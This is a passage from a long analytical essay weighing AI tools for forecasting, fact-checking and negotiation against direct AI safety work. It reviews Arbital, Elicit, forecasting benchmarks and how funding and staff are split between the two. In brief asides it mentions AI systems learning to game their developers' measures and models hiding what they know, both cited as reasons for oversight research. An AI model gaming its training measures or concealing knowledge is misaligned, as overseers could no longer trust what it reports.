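Proponents reply that some AI-for-reasoning work is meant to change the incentives. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that when countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off, it is often because they can't share information honestly or make promises the other side believes. The AI companies that want to slow down have the same difficulty. According to Fortune (2026), they want neutral, government-backed rules and a way to verify that everyone is slowing down.

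Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how AI might provide that verification. Two rivals would agree on a list of questions, such as whether either is training a model above a certain size. An AI auditor would read one side's confidential records, ask for anything that seemed missing, and report its answers to both. It would also say how complete its access had been and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. The auditor's operators would then delete the records. In the model above, a trusted auditor would let two countries that already fear a takeover both hold back.

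This is a good answer in principle, but the technology isn't ready. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today, and the most useful kinds of verification would need to be extremely reliable. It expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses will. The same tools could also help AI companies collude against the public, or help a small group plan a coup.

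The objection from incentives applies more strongly to forecasting and fact-checking tools than to negotiation and verification tools. Negotiation and verification tools could help people who understand the danger but feel trapped, as many at the leading AI companies now seem to.

### What to do with the extra time

Even a successful agreement to slow down would not make an advanced AI system safe. Hubinger says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and a perfectly informed public would not have one either. Understanding the danger could let people halt development, but someone would still have to work out how to make the system safe.

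In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that using language models to improve public debate would be good, but wouldn't stop one company or open-source project from destroying the world a few months later. On this view, making most decision-makers wiser isn't enough, because the least careful developer determines the outcome. Coordination tools might address this problem if they covered every capable developer, but that becomes harder as more groups become able to build dangerous systems.

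Delaying dangerous AI development is worthwhile even when it leaves the technical problem unsolved. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight. Reasoning tools could help people see that they need this time and agree to take it. How much the delay lowered the risk would depend on what alignment researchers did with it. A year's pause is worth much more if a thousand people spend it on the technical problem than if nobody does, so moving all of them into tool-building would remove much of its value.

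Some research belongs to both AI-for-reasoning and alignment. Among the projects he favours for making AI better at helping people reason, Finnveden includes scalable oversight, which means giving people enough help, usually from AI, to judge the work of systems more capable than they are. He also includes methods for getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check the answer. The same methods would let a minister rely on an AI adviser and let a developer find out whether a model was hiding something. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both had teams working on scalable oversight in 2024, and most people would call that work alignment research.

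## What past reasoning projects achieved

People worried about AI have been building tools for better reasoning for more than ten years. Usage figures for these tools are fairly easy to get, but examples of decisions they changed are much harder to find, and nobody has measured an effect on catastrophic AI risk.

### Arbital

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed Arbital in 2014 as a successor to Wikipedia, and the programmer Alexei Andreev began building it with him in January 2015. Andreev's *Arbital postmortem*, published in early 2018, describes the project. Each page would explain one idea, and the software would arrange pages into a course suited to what the reader already knew. They planned to add tools for debate and for rating pages and users later. They most wanted to explain AI safety, but they thought a site about that alone, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never win general acceptance,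 so they later concentrated on mathematics.

When the Arbital team described the site, people said they wanted it. Andreev took some time to realise that they wanted to read intuitive explanations of mathematics and that almost nobody would write them. At its height Arbital had about a dozen regular contributors, who wrote a few pages a week. It had 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom arrived through Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got access at the end of 2015 but only began using the site many months later. The team then switched to debates, in which users could attach probabilities to claims, and ran into the same problem.

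One person who had agreed to think about writing for Arbital later explained that they never wrote anything because they preferred answering questions on a mathematics site, where they could help a specific person and be thanked for it. Writing for Arbital meant choosing a topic, guessing what unknown readers would find confusing, and getting little credit.

In 2017 Andreev announced in *What's up with Arbital?* that he would build a blogging platform instead, "because it will help with x-risk" (existential risk). When a commenter asked how a new microblogging platform would do that, he replied that it was only the first step. He planned to build something people wanted to use, wait for mass adoption, and then gradually steer the discussions toward the truth.

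By then the project had moved from mathematics to debate to blogging, while its supposed final benefit had stayed the same. A theory of change that fits three different products does little to help a team choose between them. Andreev later shelved the blogging platform, partly because he was exhausted and partly because it "no longer obviously helps with AI safety".

Some of this fits the charge. Andreev writes that he would rather code than talk to users, and nobody on the team had experience recruiting writers or much liked doing it, so the job they neglected was one they would not have enjoyed. A commenter pointed out that they could have tested demand by asking people to write explanations before building anything. But Andreev burned out badly in early 2017 and probably again that summer, so the work can't have been very comfortable. He concedes that the team never finished the product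 Yudkowsky had in mind, so they never tested Yudkowsky's prediction that it would attract users.

Arbital's most durable result was some writing about alignment by Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) describes how the team behind LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, rescued the articles and some of the site's features when Arbital was failing. According to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, most of these articles had fewer readers than they deserved, perhaps because the platform never took off. If so, Arbital held back the direct risk work it was supposed to promote.

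A similar project today could have a language model write the explanations, which would remove the obstacle that stopped Arbital. It would still need readers, and by 2018 Andreev thought they were scarce too.

### Elicit

Elicit found the users that Arbital lacked. Its original connection to alignment was an argument Ought made in 2022 about how to train AI systems. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a policy will reduce poverty over the next thirty years. Nobody can check the answer for decades, so developers who reward the system's final answers will reward whatever looks right to them now. They could instead divide the task into steps that a person can check, and supervise each one. These steps could include finding the relevant studies, extracting their results and judging their methods.

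Ought expected this to make AI more useful for long-range forecasting and policy, where nobody can check the results in time, and to reduce the danger of powerful systems learning to game whatever measure their developers used. It thought this was urgent because the industry's way of building AI would be hard to change once settled.

Ought said it would succeed if Elicit greatly increased the amount of good reasoning in the world and showed that a large system could work by supervised steps. On the first count, about 1,500 people a month were using Elicit at the time, and its later growth among drug companies suggests that many researchers find it useful. Elicit's record in safety research is much thinner. When a reader asked whether such a tool might also help careless people or speed up AI progress, Ought answered that it would concentrate on helping safety researchers, but admitted, "We're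 not doing this very well today." It added that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product.

Elicit later became a company with investors, but that doesn't show it abandoned its aims, because drug companies' money can pay for a tool that alignment researchers also use. However, there seems to be no published count of safety researchers who use Elicit, or any published safety result that depended on it.

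The evidence for supervising reasoning steps is mixed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that a model trained to judge each step of a mathematical solution was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had trained its R1 model's reasoning mainly by checking final answers, and that its attempts to reward individual steps had not worked well. The industry may therefore be settling on training on final answers, the method Ought feared, and a product that runs on other companies' models has little influence over how those companies train them.

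### What forecasting's supporters can point to

Effective altruists have spent far more on forecasting than on Arbital. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch estimates that they have spent about $100 million and thousands of years of people's time. He says this should have produced visible results by now. In other areas, effective altruists can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, and AI laws that passed or nearly did. He sees hardly any cases where a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something they care about.

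His total is rough. The Swift Centre disputed his claim that it had received millions, and he explained that he had added up figures from a funder's spreadsheets. Another reader guessed that funders concerned with AI and the long-term future spend about $10 million a year on forecasting, even counting projects such as *AI 2027*. That guess looks too low, since Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund alone granted $15.9 million in 2025. But correcting the total would not resolve the complaint that the money has achieved little.

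Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that the institute had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company promises to have in place as its models become more capable. He said it had also advised senior national security officials in the United States and informed research at British and American government agencies. He could not give many details, because much of the work was confidential.

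One public example he gives is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Their forecasts implied that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. Participants who disagreed about AI's effects made similar forecasts about progress on those benchmarks, so further results would not settle their disagreement. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its announcement. Rosenberg says the institute was told that the tournament had played a role.

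In this case, forecasts contributed to a decision by showing which measurements were not worth waiting for. The decision's effect on catastrophic AI risk is harder to judge. A better benchmark may help people notice a dangerous ability, but it may also give developers a new target to train for. Open Philanthropy might also have noticed without a tournament that the old benchmarks were becoming less useful.

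Rosenberg's other public evidence mostly shows that the institute's work gets attention. Newspapers and major reports on AI cite the institute, and its estimate that AI would soon match the best human forecasters interested national security officials. *AI 2027* received even more attention. JD Vance, the US Vice President, said in 2025 that he had read it. Very little writing about AI risk reaches anyone that senior, but there is no public sign that reading it changed any of his decisions. A forecaster at the Swift Centre asked why *AI 2027* should not count as a success for forecasting, but Abramovitch thinks its predictions were so aggressive that they will make people who worry about AI look foolish.

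Rosenberg also wrote that forecasting research had fallen far short of what he had long hoped for. Forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research that explains the arguments, and for most topics nobody has done that research. The institute had also found fewer experts than he expected who predict the kind of transformation that AI company leaders describe, which makes it hard to test that view against predictions of more gradual change.

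### Confidential successes

One reader objected that Rosenberg's defence rested mostly on its arguments about AI, so funders should judge the institute against other AI safety work, which is a tougher comparison. The same reader complained that saying a forecast had "informed" a policy doesn't show that the policy changed, let alone improved. Rosenberg accepted the comparison with other AI work and said most of the institute's money had gone to AI projects.

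Another reader doubted that influence on scaling policies was good, arguing that the policies are weak or that companies ignore them when profits are at stake. The superforecasters' median estimate in the 2022 tournament was only a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, so advice based on their views might have weakened the policies further. Rosenberg answered that the work had mainly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts broadly agree. That is a fair reply about the content of the advice, but outsiders still can't tell what any company did with it.

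A forecasting institute's claims of confidential influence are only weak evidence to outsiders, because an institute with great influence and one with almost none could describe their secret work in much the same words. The claims may still be true, since government departments rarely let advisers publish their advice on sensitive decisions.

Rosenberg says the institute shows its case studies to its funders, who are in a better position to judge. Their behaviour is ambiguous. Coefficient Giving has closed its Forecasting Fund, but it says it still makes its key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. It evidently thinks some of the work is worth paying for, but no longer sees a need for a separate fund.

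Rosenberg promised a longer account of the institute's impact. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

### Forecasts that officials do not read

*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by the Swift Centre's executive director, gives a practical explanation for the thin record. The director, a former policy adviser at the British Treasury, has asked dozens of officials about the large forecasting reports philanthropists fund. Most laughed and said they had no time to read them. If advice to a minister includes a bare percentage, a senior official is likely to send it back as too technical. Both the British government and a US intelligence agency ran internal forecasting markets and later closed them.

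In the director's experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People building AI forecasting tools, some of them inside government, told the director that once a tool worked reasonably well, users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. Cheaper and more accurate forecasts would not solve this problem. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, did include software that turns vague worries into questions people can forecast. But in February 2026 the funder announced that it would fund fewer of the proposals than it had planned.

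The Swift Centre has a commercial interest in the essay's argument, since it sells the applied work that its director thinks funders neglected. The director describes once getting the Bank of England and a training programme for 50,000 British officials interested in forecasting workshops, but finding no one to pay for them. If that is typical, the weak record may be partly due to what funders chose to pay for.

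The director also thinks forecasts are more useful for exposing disagreements than for their accuracy. When two people in the same meeting give forecasts 40 percentage points apart, they discover a disagreement that words such as "likely" had hidden. The grant-maker at Founders Pledge came to a similar view while investigating a grant to start a forecasting team at a security think tank. Almost everyone consulted thought the process was valuable mainly for choosing good questions and exposing disagreements, and saw the forecasts as a by-product.

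This would be awkward for builders of automatic forecasters, because if a machine gives both officials the same number, they may not find out that they disagree, or why. Deliberation tools that first ask each person for a view would keep more of the benefit.

The clearest everyday use of forecasts in the discussion comes from economics, where one researcher uses colleagues' predictions of an experiment's result to work out how many participants it needs. The researcher would no longer run an experiment without these predictions. The researcher knew of no randomised trial testing whether forecasts change decisions, and was preparing to run one.

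### Forecasters' record on AI

A tool for judging AI risk depends on good judgement about AI, and the best human forecasters have judged AI badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. On that result alone, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by about 3.7 to 1 (8.6 ÷ 2.3).

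The pattern extends beyond one competition. In the discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Rosenberg writes that typical experts and superforecasters often underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks, with some exceptions. The organiser of the yearly survey of AI predictions reports that AI companies' revenue also grew faster than participants had expected. This finding goes against the common view that people underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimate its real-world effects, though the organiser calls the finding "a narrow and single data point".

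An official who relied on superforecasters would therefore have expected more time to prepare than there was. That is a serious failure for a method that its supporters want to use to prepare for AI. Rosenberg, who calls himself "underwhelmed" by these forecasts, thinks documenting the error was still useful, since governments would otherwise not know how far to trust each group. The institute now runs a long-term panel of experts, partly to find the individuals who predict AI best.

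Finding the people who best predict next year's benchmark scores may do little to settle larger disagreements about AI over the next decade. In the yearly survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the following year about equally well. The survey also asked so few questions that its organiser thinks readers may make too much of the rankings.

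### Progress on ForecastBench

AI forecasting systems have improved quickly, at least on benchmarks. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a set of 1,000 regularly updated questions about events that had not yet happened, so that no AI system could have learned the answers in training. The main measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

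Expert forecasters clearly beat every language model in 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published in October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101 (lower is better). That gap is about the same as the one between giving 72% and giving 68% to everything that turns out to be true. Over the previous year, the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd as models overtook it. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 and projected that it would vanish in November 2026. The institute announced likely parity in July, four months before the projected date.

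Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* focuses on the half of the benchmark that comes from prediction platforms, where a model may see the current market price before it answers. If the market is accurate, a model can look like a good forecaster by copying that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

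*The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, supports the suspicion. It tested whether any of more than 500 forecasters did better than the market prices available to them. More than two dozen would pass an ordinary one-in-twenty test by luck, so the analysis corrected for the number of comparisons, and after that correction none beat the market. It also shows that the benchmark's market and data halves count equally, although only 57 of the superforecasters' resolved questions came from markets and 521 came from data series. Each market question therefore affects their overall score about nine times as much as each data question.

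Copying market prices is a problem because a minister's hardest questions, such as whether a particular safety rule would prevent a particular disaster, have no large, well-informed market. The objection doesn't apply to the data questions, on which AI systems caught up in May, because those come without a market price. But predicting unemployment figures or share prices is also very different from judging an unprecedented technology.

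According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four of its quarterly contests between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, though one win was narrow enough to be chance. The review also cites an experiment in which 991 people made forecasts, and those with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo were 24–28% more accurate. This is better evidence for AI-for-reasoning work than a leaderboard, because it shows a tool improving what people believe. But the participants had signed up to forecast and had no decision to make.

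The review also gives a rare measurement of how much the builders of these tools contribute. Builders can write software that makes a model search for news, answer several times and combine the results. In late 2025, the five best systems with such software beat the same models without it by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good software gave roughly the same gain as waiting nine months for better models. If a tool would otherwise be equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the danger to two years after it, getting it nine months sooner has about a 19% chance (9 ÷ 48) of making it arrive in time instead of late.

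That is a substantial benefit, but it does not require many builders. Among 39 people who entered systems in the same tournament, reported hours of work barely correlated with scores (0.08), and hobbyists often finish near the top. Too little work did hurt, and everyone who reported spending more than 80 hours won prize money. But if hobbyists can do this well in their spare time, another full-time builder of general forecasting systems probably adds little.

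### The 2025 fellowship

The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship is the most direct test of paying safety-minded people to build AI reasoning tools, but also the most recent. Several of its projects have survived, which shows that some builders wanted to continue and that the foundation thought some of the work promising.

It doesn't show that anyone outside the field depends on the tools. No one seems to have published an evaluation of who uses them or whether they have changed a decision. A twelve-week programme could hardly have produced such evidence by early 2026, but it could have by now. The foundation could publish a list of every project, including the abandoned ones, with each tool's number of regular users and one decision it affected.

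### Alignment and governance by the same test

A few disappointing projects are only weak evidence that reasoning projects never work. Suppose that one project in twenty greatly reduces the risk and the others do nothing. The chance that four in a row would fail is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so four failures are only slightly more likely if such projects never work. It would take about fourteen failures in a row for that result to be twice as likely if they never work. Abramovitch replies that funders who bet on rare successes must also be willing to stop when none comes. The grant-maker at Founders Pledge thinks it is too early to know whether forecasting has been useful.

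The available cases are not a fair sample either. Few failed projects leave a detailed account, which makes the field look more successful than it is. Andreev wrote frankly about Arbital, but he had earlier found "a huge graveyard" of similar projects. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's work is confidential, which may make the field look less successful. Small benefits spread over many people are also easy to miss. For example, thousands of readers can form slightly better views about AI from a newspaper article that quotes a forecast, though some may have been misled by forecasts that were too low.

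Direct risk work has similar problems. The most widely used product of alignment research is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly for safety reasons. It became a standard way to turn a language model into a chatbot and changed what every major AI company did. Its effect on catastrophic AI risk is disputed, because it made models better behaved but also made them useful enough to attract investment that now funds more powerful ones.

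Governance work has a better public record of changing decisions. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and anyone can find out who campaigned for it. Part of this advantage is that laws are public and advice usually isn't. Nobody has measured how much the law reduces the risk, and campaigners can exaggerate their part in a law just as forecasters can exaggerate their influence on a policy. The complaint that scaling policies are weak also applies to the governance researchers who helped design and promote them.

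Rosenberg thinks the institute should be compared with think tanks that work on AI policy and with organisations that publish data, and says he has been disappointed by most attempts to evaluate either. An outside evaluator could examine both kinds of organisation by asking the officials and executives they advised what those people would have done without the advice. The evaluator would need to see confidential material. Abramovitch has offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and says he might change his mind, but neither side has said publicly whether the institute accepted.

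## Whether the work draws people and money away from direct risk work

The thin record of reasoning projects would matter little if their staff would otherwise have done nothing about catastrophic AI risk. It would matter a great deal if most of them would have become alignment researchers. Displacement is the share of effort in AI-for-reasoning work that would otherwise have gone to direct risk work. It enters the calculation like this:

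net effect of one more worker = value of the tool work − (displacement × value of the direct work forgone)

Suppose direct risk work is worth three times as much per person, and count one builder's work as 1. The effect of one more builder is then:

- at 20% displacement: 1 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.4
- at 50% displacement: 1 − (0.5 × 3) = −0.5
- at one-third displacement: 1 − (⅓ × 3) = 0

Even if direct work is three times as valuable as AI-for-reasoning work, adding builders still reduces the risk as long as fewer than one in three of them would otherwise have done direct work. If it is ten times as valuable, the limit is one in ten.

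Funders need this calculation because they don't know what each builder would do without the money. If an engineer has offers from both a fact-checking project and an alignment lab, taking the first means turning down the second, so displacement is 100%. The same figures can therefore justify a funder's decision to pay for tools and that engineer's decision to work on alignment.

How much direct work is lost also depends on who would do it instead. If the engineer turns down the alignment lab and the lab hires a runner-up who does the job 80% as well, the loss is 0.6, and she does more good by building tools. If the lab finds nobody suitable, the loss is the full 3. Tool-builders are replaceable too, which reduces the good she adds by building tools.

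### How many people should do it

Forethought proposed that about 30% of the existential-risk field should work on useful AI applications, and thought the share could easily pass half by the time those applications become important. Not all of this work would be a shift away from direct risk work, because the figures also cover risk-targeted AI systems, and using AI to automate alignment research is direct risk work by another method. Forethought gave no figure for reasoning tools alone.

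Its main argument against staying in ordinary technical work is that someone who prepares a task for automation may direct far more thinking than they could do themselves, and that few people have explored the possibilities. That argument is strongest for automated alignment research, where the extra thinking goes directly into the problem. A fact-checking tool also multiplies thinking, but its benefit depends on whether people adopt it and what happens after they do.

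Qureshi suggests that "a few hundred" thoughtful and entrepreneurial people should work on decision-making tools at this stage. She tells readers that they might do even more good on the problems 80,000 Hours ranks highest. She expects some of the work on tools to achieve very little or do harm, but she also says her organisation may be underrating the area.

Forethought's and Qureshi's recommendations may be closer in size than they sound. One tally in September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Forethought's 30 per cent of that total would be 330 people, which is in line with Qureshi's few hundred. Forethought's figure would be higher in practice, because the existential-risk field is larger than AI safety, but it also covers more kinds of project. The two differ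 more over what should happen next. Forethought expects a growing share of the field to move, while Qureshi wants the first few hundred people to find out whether the area is promising before many others follow.

### Money and staff

Direct risk work now gets far more money than forecasting and reasoning tools do. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grant-makers, estimates that Coefficient Giving spent $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and will spend $1 billion in 2026. It expects Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, to go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. The total for all the funders it lists is roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026.

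These figures are rough because some grants appear twice, where one funder gave money to another, and the Longview estimate doubles a half-year total. The forecast for Coefficient Giving is also uncertain. Its chief executive warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might put longer-term growth first.

Estimates for forecasting are much smaller. One reader guessed $10 million a year, including projects such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do and which many people would count as direct risk work. A reply put the total closer to $25 million, because funds with other names also make forecasting grants. On these guesses, forecasting received 2% to 5% as much money as AI safety did in 2025, so moving all of it to direct risk work would have increased the budget for that work by at most 5%.

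Only part of that money was for AI tools. Coefficient Giving originally planned to spend $8–10 million on its call for AI forecasting and reasoning projects, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It was mainly interested in high-stakes decisions, but expected only a minority of the projects to focus directly on global catastrophes. A critic could reasonably ask why money meant for catastrophic risk should pay for the other projects.

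Direct risk work kept growing while funders also spent money on tools. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its grants for technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, while its Forecasting Fund was still open. Tools and direct risk work began to compete more directly for money after that fund closed on 30 March 2026, because some of Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants now come from Navigating Transformative AI, the fund that also pays for alignment and governance.

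Putting AI-for-reasoning work and direct risk work in one fund could also make the comparison fairer. Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to spend so that the last dollar in each area does about as much good as the last dollar in any other. If it succeeded, the last forecasting grant would be worth about as much as the last alignment grant, and moving money between them would gain little. A critic who thinks direct work is worth three times as much at the margin must think the funder has misjudged the value of one or the other. That is possible, especially since the chief executive now wants staff to think less about marginal trade-offs and more about ambitious goals.

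Staff numbers are harder to compare. Nobody seems to have published a count of people building reasoning tools, and Qureshi knew of only a handful of projects. The figure of 1,100 for AI safety is also doubtful. A researcher at one centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the tally, and thought the method missed many academics. Someone at another centre said perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

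Suppose, using invented numbers, that 150 people build reasoning tools, half of them would otherwise do direct risk work, and a direct worker produces three units of value for every one a tool builder produces. Closing the field would lose 150 units and gain 225 (75 × 3). The net gain of 75 is what 25 direct workers produce, or about 2% of a workforce of 1,100. But if 330 people left direct work to build tools, the net loss would be 660 units (330 × 2), which is what 220 direct workers produce, or a fifth of the workforce. The charge is therefore a much stronger objection to a large migration into the field than to the field at its present size.

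### Whether the builders could do direct work

Direct risk work is hard to get into. MATS, a programme that prepares people for careers in AI safety, admits about 4–7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Someone who fails to get in and builds a forecasting tool instead may be taking very little away from direct risk work.

But an applicant rejected from one programme can still find a job elsewhere, and people able to run a software project are probably stronger candidates than most. Their skills may also have become more useful. Coefficient Giving concluded in early 2025 that better AI models had made safety experiments more tractable, so that technical progress depended less on finding useful lines of research and more on funding and talent. Experiments on language models require a lot of software, and people who build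 AI tools already know how to write it.

At least one prominent builder of reasoning tools, Ozzie Gooen, was able to move to direct risk work. He founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in 2019 to build software for reasoning with probabilities, mainly for researchers trying to do good. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), he announced that he was leaving for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind. He had become more worried that powerful AI would arrive soon, found QURI's computing budget limiting, and decided after much deliberation that the new job had higher expected value for him. QURI no longer has any full-time employees.

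His decision supports the charge's comparison between the two kinds of work, at least for someone with his options in 2026. It doesn't show that he would have spent the previous seven years on alignment research if not for QURI. There were fewer alignment jobs in 2019, and we don't know whether anyone would have offered him one. His years working on tools evidently didn't prevent him from getting an alignment job later.

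By contrast, one reader who offered to take over QURI was trying to return to grant-making in AI safety, expected to fail, and wanted QURI as a "plan B". If they were right about their chances, their work on reasoning tools would displace almost no direct work.

People also move from direct risk work into forecasting. A Swift Centre staff member who defended forecasting against Abramovitch's criticism had been head of policy at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI. This move is closer to what critics fear, although the Swift Centre has done several projects on AI safety.

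The most worrying displacement is of founders. People trying to expand AI-for-reasoning work have said that founders are harder to find than money, and direct risk work is short of the same people. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, is starting a fund for AI safety and governance that will also support forecasting. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the fund as a bet that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive and that the field has too few organisations. *Closing the LTFF*, about the end of the fund's predecessor, reports that other funders are considering how to use billions of dollars from AI company employees.

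If money is about to become plentiful, a grant for a reasoning tool takes less away from direct work than it used to. But a founder who chooses reasoning tools may take more away, because the new money can't fund alignment organisations that nobody has started.

### New people and new money

Work on reasoning tools may attract people who would never have become alignment researchers, since projects need product managers and operations staff as well as programmers. Qureshi gives the example of Jungwon Byun, who worked in financial services before co-founding Ought and is now Elicit's chief operating officer. But Byun changed careers partly because she had become interested in the risks of advanced AI, so she might have found another way to work on them.

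Some of the money for AI-for-reasoning work comes from customers and investors, who would probably not have spent it on alignment research. Drug companies pay for Elicit, and the Swift Centre gets most of its income from clients. One defender of forecasting said that AI companies pay the Forecasting Research Institute for work on safety planning.

Investment that takes nothing from charitable budgets can still draw people away from direct risk work. If an investor's money lets Elicit hire ten more engineers, some of them may have been considering safety research. Companies can usually pay more than non-profits, so they may draw away more people than the same project would if it relied on grants.

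Large AI companies also compete for these people, and can pay more than reasoning-tool projects. Coefficient Giving says that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at these companies, and that they consider that work about as useful as making grants. Cutting funding for fact-checking software would do little to help a non-profit compete with such offers.

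No published study appears to have measured how much AI-for-reasoning work draws people and money away from direct risk work, but Coefficient Giving is well placed to collect some evidence. After applications had closed, it decided to fund fewer AI reasoning projects than planned, so some applicants probably missed out on money they would otherwise have received. It could ask them what they did next. If 10% moved into alignment or governance, such grants probably draw few applicants away from direct risk work. If 60% did, the charge is much stronger. Some of the others may have built their tools anyway, which would show that they didn't need the grant.

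### Forecasting as a route into direct work

Defenders of forecasting argue that it brings people into direct risk work as well as drawing them away. In the debate over Abramovitch's essay, one defender cited Joel Becker, a former top-ranked Manifold trader who joined METR and worked on its studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, and Peter Wildeford, another successful forecaster, now works on AI policy. If funders will soon have more money than good people to give it to, a forecasting competition that identifies a few of them could pay for itself.

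Critics asked whether forecasting had helped these people or whether talented people tend to be good at both forecasting and their later work. Someone able to run METR's experiments might well have found the job without trading on Manifold. A list of forecasters who went on to succeed can't settle this, because it leaves out people who succeeded without forecasting and forecasters who didn't succeed.

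A lawyer gave better evidence, saying they could not have become involved with Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, without being one of the best forecasters on Metaculus. They later co-wrote a report on how fast robot production could grow. A critic objected that the lawyer had merely used forecasting to get more forecasting work. The lawyer replied that most of the report was research and data collection. The lawyer's high rank gave Epoch evidence of their judgement that their legal career did not, as a screening test should.

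The formula can include this benefit. At 50% displacement, each extra worker produces a net loss of 0.5 in the example above. Each person the field attracts who later does direct work they would never otherwise have done adds about 3, so the field would break even if one in six did so (0.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.17). Nobody has published the proportion who do. Abramovitch's side of the debate agreed that forecasting is an acceptable way to find talent but said that hardly anyone had used it for that.

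Forecasting also leads some people into finance. The investment firm Bridgewater has sponsored a contest on Metaculus and reportedly contacts the best entrants, and some top forecasters have gone to work for hedge funds. Forecasting will become a less useful route to a job as AI systems take it over, because a person's leaderboard rank will be weaker evidence that they deserve one. People who build AI reasoning tools may gain a different advantage, since experience making AI systems work reliably is useful on a safety team.

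### Tools that companies would build anyway

The first term in the formula, the value of the tool work, should count only benefits that would not exist without that work. If companies would provide 60% of a tool's benefit without safety-minded people's involvement, a builder adds 0.4 instead of 1, and the displacement at which the field breaks even falls from 33% to about 13%.

AI companies are already trying to make their models reason better, and other firms sell products built on those models. Forethought accepts that outside investment may replace this commercial work. If a charity improves a forecasting tool, a company that would have made the same improvement may turn to something else, so forecasting tools end up no better than they would have been. Forethought also notes that better technology can make a tool obsolete, as deep learning did with older translation software. Gooen has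 seen something similar with QURI's programming language, Squiggle. He thinks it still has a lot to offer, but doubts that it could support a large company now that language models are so much more powerful.

One reply is to work on what companies neglect. Coefficient Giving expects them to reduce obvious errors such as invented papers and court cases, because customers complain about those. It is less confident that they will fix subtle biases that don't hurt sales. It suggested funding tests such as asking a model to explain an answer, changing the factor it cited, and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the explanation was probably not the real reason. A customer may never notice this, but an official who relies on the explanation could be badly misled.

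Another reply is that being early has value even if a competitor soon catches up. An early project may get a tool into use before the danger it is meant for arrives. Qureshi points out that it may also attract investors or teach others how to build the next version. Forethought advises people to choose investments that will outlast the current models. A good collection of past errors in decision-making could help train many generations of AI systems, while software written around the quirks of one model may be useless within a year.

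Automation makes the objection stronger. *AI for AI for epistemics* predicts that anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly, and that the tools may eventually become "trivially cheap" to build. Rosenberg expects AI to cut the cost of good forecasts by a factor of more than 100, and sees this as a reason for optimism about the field. A critic in the same debate argued instead that if AI systems are going to use forecasts, they can also build the forecasting tools, so people can leave the work to them.

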